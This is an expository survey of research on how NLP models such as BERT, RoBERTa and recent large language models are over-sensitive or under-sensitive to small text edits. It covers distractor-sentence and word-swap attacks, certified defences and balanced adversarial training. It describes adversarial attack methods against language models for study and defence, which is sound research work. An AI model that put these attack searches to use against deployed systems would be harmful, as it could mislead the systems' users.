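Jia and Liang tested sixteen models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The models' average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program added the most damaging approved sentence, and to 46.6 when it added a random approved sentence. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentences, so the added sentences rarely misled human readers.

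In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. This fits their explanation that the models overlooked the difference between ABC and NBC. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models were also over-sensitive to irrelevant text that didn't resemble an answer. When the program instead added ten common English words, without deliberately taking any from the question, the four models' average F1 still fell from 75.7 to 46.1.

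Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found more direct support for the original explanation. They estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer by moving in small steps from an empty question to the real one and adding up each word's effect on the answer's probability. They then examined 1,000 of Jia and Liang's added sentences with a newer model. Sentences that lacked a noun or adjective that had strongly influenced the model fooled it 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the other sentences. The model was therefore sensitive to some changed words, but these were not always the ones that mattered to the question.

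Training on such sentences helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang retrained one model on passages containing them, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the ordinary model's 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

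### Questions with most of their words missing

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran a more drastic test, deleting words from the questions given to a model that answers questions about pictures. They ranked words by how often each had the most influence on an answer, then deleted all but the top few from every question. When "color" was the only word they kept, the model's accuracy was still more than half of its original 61.1%.

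That result is less striking because the model kept 44% of its original accuracy even when the questions were empty. It could often guess a likely answer from the picture alone, and including the word "color" raised its accuracy only a little.

Some of Mudrakarta and colleagues' smaller edits are better evidence of under-sensitivity. The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. In a larger test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model kept its answer on 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. Many of the new questions make no sense, though, so they have no correct answer for the model to switch to.

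The same model was also over-sensitive. When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "in not a lot of words" before each question, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 35.5%. They tested three such phrases, built from words that influenced the model, and it answered only 19% of questions correctly with all three. With three similar phrases made from less influential words, such as "tell me", that figure was 46.9%. A second model, which answers questions about tables, was also both under-sensitive and over-sensitive. It needed only five words to reach half of its accuracy, and four empty phrases together cut that accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Relying on the wrong words can therefore cause both errors.

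Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest version of a question that would still produce the same answer. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the model's confidence, as long as its answer stayed the same. They tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest version.

Feng and colleagues cut a SQuAD question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on down to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 78% to 91%. They shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words. In natural language inference, they shortened only the hypothesis, to an average of 1.5 words.

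On 200 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, people's F1 fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with these remnants. When people compared a remnant with a version shortened at random to the same length, they preferred the remnant only 54% of the time.

The question "did" has no correct answer, so it fails the condition Tramèr and colleagues set for under-sensitivity, that people must be able to agree on a label. The model had to pick a phrase from the passage whatever the question, so it could indicate uncertainty only through lower confidence, and its confidence mostly didn't fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of under-sensitivity.

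The early steps of a deletion can be more informative than the words left at the end. In the question about the Broncos, the first word deleted was "Broncos". Deleting that one word clearly made the question unanswerable, because a reader could no longer tell which team it was about, but the model still answered "Stanford" with about the same confidence.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be less certain about remnants. The new training objective was:

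(log-probability of the correct answers to normal questions) + λ × (entropy of the answers to remnants)

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and λ sets how much entropy counts in training. After this training, the SQuAD remnants averaged 5.0 words, and people's F1 on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. One question that had previously been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", which a person could probably answer from the passage. The model's accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

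They also tested a second model, with a different design, on 150 remnants from natural language inference, and its label matched the first model's 81.3% of the time. With three labels, chance agreement would be about a third. The problem probably comes from cues in the remnants that both models had learned from the same training data.

### Changed questions that the passage can't answer

Welbl and colleagues avoided both problems with remnants by using mostly readable questions and testing models that could abstain. Their main model was a large BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with over 43,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer. For these, the correct output is "no answer".

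Their program replaced names in a question with other names of the same type, or words with other words of the same part of speech. It searched for a changed question to which the model gave the same answer with a higher probability. This requirement is strict because it excludes cases where the model repeats its answer with slightly less confidence, which are also errors.

The search for word replacements succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a small budget and on up to 95% with a larger one. The search for name replacements succeeded on 54.7% at the largest budget in their main comparison. Welbl and colleagues then checked 100 successful edits of each kind by hand:

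| | Names replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the answer changed or disappeared | 84% | 51% |
| Grammatical error | 6% | 10% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Same answer as before | 5% | 15% |

If these samples are typical, the search found a valid name replacement for about 46% of questions (84% of 54.7%) and a valid word replacement for at most about 48%. The large gap between the two raw success rates therefore came mostly from invalid edits. Some questions may have had a valid edit that the search missed because it stopped at the first success.

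Models failed less often when they could abstain. With a small search budget, a model trained on the older SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, failed on 70% of questions, compared with 34% for the SQuAD 2.0 model. With the larger budget, RoBERTa failed on 34.5% of questions and BERT on 54.7%.

Welbl and colleagues tried two kinds of extra training on altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct output. One used random name replacements, and the other used replacements that the search had found to fool the model. The accuracies below count only exactly correct answers.

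| Training | Successful attacks | Accuracy, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| With random replacements | 18.9% | 66.1% | 80.7% |
| With replacements found by search | 28.3% | 69.0% | 77.1% |

The model trained on random replacements abstained correctly more often but lost four percentage points on questions that had an answer, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of its improvement may therefore come from abstaining more readily rather than reading more closely. Still, it seems to have read somewhat more carefully, because its F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on questions with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, where it could not succeed by abstaining.

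### A goal that almost went in

The cleanest test of under-sensitivity is an edit that replaces one correct answer with another. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) wrote a program that produces reports of imaginary football matches. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel, but changing "curled in" to "almost curled in" makes it Collins.

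The program can cancel a goal in six ways, including "couldn't curl in", "didn't succeed in curling in" and "was prevented from curling in". Because it generates the match, it can always supply the correct answer, and no one has to label the edited reports.

A wrong answer could still have another cause. A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs may simply be bad at comparing distances in football reports. Schlegel and colleagues therefore made three versions of every report:

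- The baseline has the original sentence, and the answer is Daniel.
- The intervention has the altered sentence, and the answer is Collins.
- The control omits the sentence about Daniel altogether, and the answer is again Collins.

A model that gets the baseline and the control right can handle the question and can find Collins. If it then fails on the intervention, the likely reason is the added word. Schlegel and colleagues' score, Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation (DICE), uses only these cases:

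DICE = (reports with all three versions right) ÷ (reports with the baseline and control right)

If a model gets the baseline and control right for 50 of 100 reports, and the intervention right for 10 of those 50, its DICE score is 20%. Its paired accuracy over all three versions is 10%, because that measure also counts the 50 reports where the model got the baseline or control wrong.

Schlegel and colleagues tested twelve models, each trained on four different datasets, on 4,200 sets of reports. The average DICE score was 19% and the best was 40%. People got 87% of the altered reports right. The models did worst with adverbs such as "almost" (14%) and best with explicit negation such as "didn't succeed in" (26%).

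These errors were mostly under-sensitivity. When a model failed only on the altered version, it repeated the baseline answer 82% of the time. Since models failed on 81% of the reports that counted, they repeated the baseline answer on about two thirds of them (82% of 81%).

Expressions such as "almost" appeared in 5% to 22% of the passages in the models' training sets, but they seldom affected an answer. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 training questions whose answers were close to such an expression and found only one where the expression affected the answer. A model could therefore ignore these expressions during training with almost no effect on its performance.

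A BERT model trained on 12,000 baseline reports and 12,000 altered ones reached a DICE score of 98%. Part of that score came from regularities in the program's reports. A version that wasn't given the question still got 28% of the altered reports right, about twice as many as it would have by guessing among answers of the right type. Schlegel and colleagues point out that although a low score reveals a failure, a high score doesn't prove that a model understands the text.

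### Both errors in the same dialogue systems

The experiments so far mostly tested for one error at a time. Niu and Bansal applied both harmless and meaning-changing edits to the same systems. Two of these systems generate replies to people seeking technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Niu and Bansal again used F1, this time to compare the technical verbs in each generated reply with those in the reply a person had given.

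One model, VHRED, scored 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages. Its score fell to 5.38 when a program replaced words with paraphrases and to 4.25 when another model rewrote the whole message. The score was 6.06 when the program added a negation to each message and 5.85 when it substituted antonyms. Neither differed significantly from 5.94. Niu and Bansal concluded that the model ignored changes of meaning.

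F1 is weak evidence for this conclusion. At a score of about 6, the model's replies already had so little in common with the human ones that they could change completely without affecting the score. Niu and Bansal also used a more useful measure, the similarity between the replies before and after each edit, which they computed from averaged word vectors, with 1 meaning no difference. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.69 after a negation and 0.58 after word-level paraphrasing, although the edited messages were equally similar to the originals in both cases (0.96). VHRED did change its replies when a message was negated, but it changed them more when a message was only reworded. The second model showed the same pattern, with 0.81 after a negation and 0.74 after paraphrasing.

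Niu and Bansal also trained the models to distinguish the original messages from their negated versions. This training penalised a model unless negating the message made the original reply clearly less probable. VHRED's score on negated messages then fell to 5.01, as intended, while its score on ordinary messages stayed at 6.07.

Niu and Bansal's third system consisted of two bots that each had a private list and had to find the one entry that appeared on both. The bots could exchange messages or guess an entry, and they succeeded in 94% of conversations. When Niu and Bansal replaced all words with random ones, except names and other list items, the bots succeeded in 95%. With entirely random messages, they still succeeded in 82%, because each could learn from the other's guesses. Their high success rate was therefore not evidence that they understood each other's sentences.

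### Paraphrases and traps in Chinese search questions

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DuReader_robust*, built a test for both errors from questions and texts on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. One part has about 1,200 paraphrased questions with unchanged answers. The other has about 800 questions about passages that contain a "trap", which is a phrase that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. Tang and colleagues call falling for the trap over-stability, as Jia and Liang did. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

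| Model | Ordinary questions | Paraphrased questions | Questions with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7% | 53.3% | 16.8% |
| ERNIE | 66.7% | 58.1% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 28.2% |

The traps seem to hurt performance far more than the paraphrases do, but the two parts are not matched in difficulty. Tang and colleagues kept a trap question only if it fooled a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa. They applied a similar filter to only half of the paraphrases.

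Such filtering can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a model gets 70% of both kinds of question right. If testers keep only the trap questions it fails, it will score 0% on them. If half of the paraphrases in the final set were selected the same way, it will score 35% on the paraphrases overall. The effect is smaller for a model that wasn't used for the filtering, but BERT would still be tested on questions that a similar model had already got wrong.

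The trap questions are also new, written by language experts rather than edited from old ones. A model has no earlier answer to keep, so the results can't be used to calculate an under-sensitivity rate. Comparing models on the same part of the test is safer. The large RoBERTa beat BERT by 11 percentage points on the traps, even though a RoBERTa model had helped to select them.

### Current models and sentences without nouns

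All of these results come from models made in 2020 or earlier. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (November 2026) tested word deletion again, this time on eight large language models. They removed every noun from the premise and hypothesis of natural language inference items and measured how often the models still chose the original label.

The experiments used two datasets, MNLI and ANLI. In MNLI, crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, and they often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never". A model can use these words to guess the label without reading the premise. In ANLI, people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, which left fewer such cues.

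Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

retained share = (accuracy after deletion − chance) ÷ (accuracy before − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% retains 65% of its margin above chance. The table shows the share retained when nouns are removed from the text. The last two columns are for new items, described below.

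| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

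A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI retained 72% there, so the newer models behave much like the older one. Grok 4.7 is the exception on the two published datasets, retaining almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It was the only model that reasoned before answering, but it answered only 400 items per task, and one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning causes the difference.

The evidence is mostly against the models having memorised MNLI, although it is old and widely available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public training data closely related to that of the OLMo models and found 21% of MNLI's premises. They found more than 70% of the premises from the first two parts of ANLI, where the models retained much less. Items with a premise in the training data were also no more resistant to deletion than the others.

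The new items are a stronger test because no model could have seen them. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its cues. Volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. All eight models retained more on the items in MNLI's style.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis next deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never". The order reversed for the seven models they tested this way, which retained 42% to 59% on items in MNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the others. One would expect this if cues in the small words had protected the MNLI-style items. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one volunteer's label.

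Models that use shortcuts may still be able to do the task. On the new items without cues, they got 93% to 98% right when no words were missing.

Models can also answer from existing knowledge when the text is missing. On yes/no questions about biomedical research, five of the models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing when they saw none of the evidence. Removing the evidence doesn't change the facts, so a model that answers correctly from existing knowledge has made no error.

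These percentages are not under-sensitivity rates. The prompts required one of the three labels, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored answers against the original label, even where the deletion left a person unable to choose a label. A model that responded to the deletion by answering "neutral" would be marked wrong on every item originally labelled entailment or contradiction.

The models did react to the edits. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Where the models' scores allow it, the table corrects for this shift towards one label by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have retained 22% on MNLI instead of 49%. The corrected figure measures how much information about the original label remains in the model's scores, while the uncorrected figure is closer to what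 a user would see. A fourth option, "can't tell", would have shown whether the models could detect sentences that no longer made sense.

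## Why curing one error can worsen the other

The usual cure for over-sensitivity is to train a model to give the same answer to a text and to everything close to it. If a nearby text has a different true label, this training teaches the model to label it wrongly. Jacobsen and colleagues made this argument for images in 2019, Tramèr and colleagues developed it in 2020, and Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in text.

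### The argument from distance

Programs often measure how close two sentences are by turning each into a vector and comparing the vectors. The positive sentence "The soup was good" might be at a distance of 0.2 from "The soup was bad" and 0.4 from "The soup was scrumptious". These numbers are invented, but the order is plausible because many vectors depend on which words appear near each other, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, while "scrumptious" is rare.

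Now suppose a developer trains the model to answer "positive" on every sentence within some radius of the original, and the training works perfectly:

| Radius | "The soup was bad" (0.2) | "The soup was scrumptious" (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under-sensitivity possible | Over-sensitivity possible |
| 0.3 | Under-sensitivity certain | Over-sensitivity possible |
| 0.5 | Under-sensitivity certain | Correct |

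No radius rules out both errors, because any radius that covers the synonym also covers the antonym. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the distance at which trouble starts:

ε*(x) = the smallest distance from x to any x′ with O(x′) ≠ O(x)

The argument again assumes that people can agree on a label for x′. If a model answers O(x) everywhere within a radius larger than ε*(x), it also gives that answer to the nearest text with a different label, where that answer is wrong. This holds however the model works, so it also applies to larger or better models.

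This tradeoff depends on the distance disagreeing with the labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. With an aligned distance, "scrumptious" would be closer to the original than "bad" would be, and a radius between the two would prevent both errors. But they prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one could label a new text correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

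The conclusion also fails if the radius is smaller than ε*(x), although the model may then still be over-sensitive to synonyms further away. It fails too if training leaves the model free to react to some nearby texts, as most training does, or if the developer uses a list of allowed replacements instead of a radius. With a list, a model can treat "good" and "scrumptious" alike and still treat "bad" differently, as long as "bad" is not on the list. Most defences against word swaps use such lists, so the argument applies to them only if the list is poorly chosen. Experiments are needed to find out whether well-chosen lists also do harm.

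Distance between vectors still seems to be a poor guide to meaning, even in newer models. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared vectors from large language models such as LLaMA-3 with those from older models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of sentences that differed by a synonym, an antonym or an added negation. They expected antonyms and negations to move the vectors a long way, but this did not clearly happen for any model. They suspect that the many shared words hide the one that differs. This doesn't prove that swapping in an antonym moves a vector less than swapping in a synonym, and a model can still act on a small difference between vectors.

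### What happened with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on images of handwritten digits, where developers had already made models very resistant to noise. They altered digits until people read them as different digits, then used several models to classify them. When the edits changed only a few pixels, an ordinary model gave the same new label as people 80% of the time. Five models built to resist noise did so only 27% to 58% of the time.

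One of the attacked models had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its answer would still match the original label if an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program altered within this limit, the model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time, but matched the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied after the images were altered.

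The harm also extended beyond the radius used in training. Models trained to ignore changes of up to 0.2 were more likely than an ordinary model to miss label-changing edits of 0.3 or more. Their resistance to noise did not extend in this way. If the same is true of text, training a model to ignore synonyms could make it ignore antonyms too, even if the synonym list used in training contains no antonyms.

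Ordinary test accuracy can miss this damage because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of similar inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which each input has two features. The first always determines the true label, but a small change to the input can reverse it. The second takes a much larger change to reverse, and it matches the label almost always in the collected data but only about half the time elsewhere. A model that relies on the second feature resists noise and scores well on the test set, but its prediction stays the same when an edit reverses only the first. The overall mood of a restaurant review resembles the second feature because it usually matches the opinion of the food and barely changes when one opinion word is reversed.

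One proposed remedy is to vary the misleading feature in the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary model.

Ordinary training can cause under-sensitivity too. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the standard training objective rewards a model for predicting the labels, but not for using more features once a few are enough. They built images with completely different content to which a classifier assigned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels.

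Ignoring relevant information can also cause both errors. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that used a point's distance from the centre to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions it lay on. The classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates, yet it was right almost every time on ordinary test points. An attacker could slide a point around the outer sphere until the classifier placed it on the inner one, which is over-sensitivity. The attacker could also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates without changing the answer, which is under-sensitivity. Using all 500 coordinates would cure both. The trade-off therefore applies to remedies that make a model ignore more, but a remedy that makes it use better information may avoid it.

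### How many words a task depends on

Ignoring small edits does more harm in tasks where the true label depends on more of the words. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) found a way to measure this dependence, starting from functions that turn a string of bits into one bit. The sensitivity of such a function at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. It equals the length of the string for a function that reports whether the number of 1s is even, and zero for a function that always gives the same output.

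Words need a more careful definition, since most random replacements produce nonsense. Hahn and colleagues pick a group of words P in a text x, have a language model fill the gap in ways that suit the rest of the text, and measure how much the label varies on a scale from −1 to +1:

s(f, x, P) = variance of f over texts that differ from x only in P

A text's block sensitivity is the largest sum of these variances that any division of the text into separate groups can give. It is roughly the number of separate places where a plausible edit could change the label.

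Ten replacements for "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" all left the sentence positive, because the other adjectives made another compliment the natural fit, so the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing "funny" sometimes gave "bleak", and the variance was 0.58. Block sensitivity was 0.93 for the first sentence and 1.88 for the second.

Among 15 tasks, sentiment analysis had low block sensitivity. A textual entailment task (RTE), a paraphrase task (MRPC) and a task about what pronouns refer to had the highest averages. In one entailment example, the premise reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". The program found five separate places where an edit could break the entailment, including changing "Apple" to "Google" in the hypothesis.

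Hahn and colleagues used RoBERTa's answers in place of true labels, so high sensitivity could have come from RoBERTa's own over-sensitivity. To check, they had people label the edited texts for one sentiment task and for RTE. Sensitivity estimates based on people's labels correlated strongly with those based on RoBERTa's (0.85 and 0.91), and RTE remained the more sensitive task.

Simple models can't predict a label that depends on many parts of the text at once. Hahn and colleagues prove that if a model averages features of *k* neighbouring words at a time, its block sensitivity has an upper limit proportional to *k*², however long the text is. An LSTM has no such limit in theory, but in their experiments it learned low-sensitivity functions much faster than high-sensitivity ones. On RTE, their LSTM did no better than chance and had a sensitivity of only about 0.5 on every input, so it hardly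 reacted to edits even though it hadn't been trained to resist synonym swaps.

The time needed to compute block sensitivity exactly grows exponentially with the length of the text. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster estimate for single words. Its program repeatedly picks a word whose replacement seems likely to change the classifier's label. A language model replaces the word in the sentences that contain it, and the program checks whether the label flips and updates the word's average score.

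Pandey and colleagues score a word by counting how often a classifier's label flips when the word is replaced. In tweets to airlines from CheckList's tests, "Newark" scored 0.04, "exceptional" 0.62, "creepy" 0.76 and one user name 0.93. A classifier should react when someone replaces "exceptional" with a word of the opposite sentiment, but a new user name shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. Because the score doesn't use true labels, a high value can mean either a correct response or an over-sensitive one. The score is useful for finding words to examine, but it doesn't measure either error.

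### Guarantees against word swaps

A search can miss a harmful swap, so some researchers have tried to prove that none exists. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed an attacker to replace every word of a text with one of up to eight near neighbours. A typical IMDB review then has about 10³¹ versions, far too many to test. Instead, Jia and colleagues calculate limits that hold for all of them:

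1. For each word, they find the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its allowed replacements.
2. They work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer of the network could take for any vectors in those boxes.
3. They repeat this layer by layer until they have an upper limit on the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is.

If even this limit corresponds to a correct answer, no allowed combination of swaps can fool the model. The limits can be too pessimistic, so Jia and colleagues also trained their models to lower them:

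training loss = (1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper limit on the loss

Here κ sets how much weight the guarantee gets. Their best IMDB model was provably right on every version of 74.2% of reviews. Its accuracy under Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search was 75.0%, compared with 7.9% for the same kind of model after ordinary training and 35.2% after training on randomly swapped words. But the guarantee lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

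Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler solution, giving neighbouring words the same vector. If "film" and "movie" have the same vector, swapping them can't change a model's answer. But words linked by a chain of neighbours must then all share one vector, and this put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group. The group included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a model built this way couldn't have distinguished praise from criticism.

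The same chains limit how robust any model should be. If a model never changes its answer when a word in any text is replaced with a neighbour, it must keep its answer at each step from "good" to "bad" and give both reviews the same label. A correct model has to change its answer somewhere along the way. Jia and colleagues' guarantees avoid this contradiction because they cover only the swaps around particular test reviews.

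Their method was hard to apply to large models such as BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, found a way that only requires reading off a model's answers. They make many copies of a text, replace each word in every copy with a random choice from a list of related words, and take the most common answer. Swapping a word for its synonym changes this vote only slightly, because the two words have overlapping lists. Ye and colleagues calculate the most that any label's share of the vote could change, which they call *q*:

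q = 1 − (the product of the smallest overlaps for all the words)

No allowed swap can change the winning label if it leads the runner-up by more than 2*q*. For example, if 95% of the copies are labeled positive and 5% negative, the lead is 0.90, so the guarantee holds if *q* is below 0.45. The vote comes from a random sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error.

Ye and colleagues also train the model on randomly altered texts so that it learns to handle them. On IMDB reviews, an ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. With Ye and colleagues' method, BERT was certifiably right on 87.35% of reviews.

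The length of the lists matters a great deal. These are results for a smaller network on IMDB:

| Words per list | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With 1,000 words per list, nearly every correct answer comes with a guarantee, but the model misjudges about a third of ordinary reviews. It has become more stable but worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Long lists probably mix words with different sentiments, because Ye and colleagues also build them from chains of synonyms. Their default of 100 words barely reduces accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the model still notices a reversed opinion. Both teams tested their models only on swaps meant to be harmless.

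### The test with antonyms

Chen and colleagues ran the missing test by training BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random synonym swaps and attacking them after every pass through the training data, using both the synonym and antonym searches described earlier. For natural language inference (the MNLI dataset), they left out antonym edits to items labelled "neutral", since the true label would often stay the same. For paraphrase identification (QQP, a set of questions from Quora), they made antonym edits only to duplicate questions.

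In one MNLI item, the premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts", and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. The premise entails the hypothesis, and an ordinary BERT model predicted "entailment" with 99.3% confidence. Replacing "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment, because the premise doesn't mention employees. BERT still predicted "entailment", with 99.5% confidence.

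The table shows how often each search succeeded, so lower numbers are better. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training, which also trains the model on edited texts that fooled it. Balanced training is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Task and model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
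| | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| QQP, BERT | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 91.2% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
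| | A2T | 91.1% | 13.0% | 42.4% |
| | SAFER | 91.3% | 4.9% | 46.1% |
| | Balanced | 91.0% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

SAFER made the synonym attack much less successful and the antonym attack more successful in all four cases. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the synonym attack would have seen a large improvement against that attack and almost no loss of accuracy.

For BERT on MNLI, SAFER lowered the synonym rate by 26 percentage points and raised the antonym rate by only 6. These changes can't be weighed directly against each other, because the antonym attack, unlike the synonym attack, could change only one word. With more edits, the antonym rates would probably have been higher, and the increase might have been larger or smaller. Rates can be compared down a column, between training methods, but not across a row, between attacks.

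The trade-off also grew with the strength of the training. When Chen and colleagues used smaller batches (the groups of texts a model processes before each update), the synonym attack succeeded even less often and the antonym attack more often. They suspect that the models were overfitting to the synonym swaps.

The argument from distance doesn't fully explain these results. It shows that a model must be wrong about an antonym if training forces it to ignore that antonym. But SAFER's training only forces a model to ignore the words on its synonym lists, and Ye and colleagues built those lists from vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. If Chen and colleagues' lists contained no antonyms, the models must have learned to ignore single words more generally, much as the digit models ignored larger changes than they had been trained on. The argument applies directly if some antonyms were on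 the lists, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many there were.

### Where the trade-off did not appear

For BERT on QQP, A2T lowered the synonym rate from 21.2% to 14.7% and the antonym rate from 44.9% to 36.3%. In the other three cases, it lowered the synonym rate and changed the antonym rate by no more than two percentage points. Chen and colleagues appear to have run A2T only once per model, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Still, these results are evidence against any general rule that reducing over-sensitivity increases under-sensitivity.

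The difference between the two methods fits the argument from distance. A2T teaches a model the right answer to particular edited texts that it had got wrong, so the model can still react to other nearby changes. SAFER tries to keep the answer the same across a whole neighbourhood of texts. SAFER also reduces over-sensitivity more than A2T does, though, so its harm may come only from the larger reduction.

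Chen and colleagues also tested negation, adding or removing words like "not". As training with SAFER went on, under-sensitivity to negation increased on QQP but showed no significant change on MNLI. They don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that negation words are a strong cue for contradiction in MNLI, so a model trained on it keeps reacting to them. Under-sensitivity can therefore grow for one kind of edit while staying the same for another.

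Two other datasets, tested only with BERT, also showed higher antonym rates after SAFER. The rate rose from 67.8% to 77.2% on MRPC and from 69.9% to 72.1% on SNLI, another inference dataset. Four datasets are too few to show whether a task's sensitivity predicts the size of the trade-off. MRPC was one of the most sensitive tasks in Hahn and colleagues' survey, which might suggest the most harm there, but QQP was among the least sensitive and the harm to BERT was about the same there as on MNLI.

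### Training on both kinds of edit

Balanced Adversarial Training, Chen and colleagues' remedy, shows the model a synonym edit and an antonym edit of each training text. The model should represent the synonym version much like the original and the antonym version very differently. For an original text x, a synonym version s and an antonym version a, the training loss is:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

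d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The term is zero only if the antonym version is at least the margin m further from the original than the synonym version is. Chen and colleagues call this a triplet loss because it compares three texts.

The best results came with a margin close to 1. Suppose m = 1 and the synonym version starts at a distance of 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.1, as in the misaligned case. The penalty is 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.2. If training moves them to 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3. The method changes the model's own vectors until distance agrees better with meaning, at least for these edits, rather than looking for a better distance in advance.

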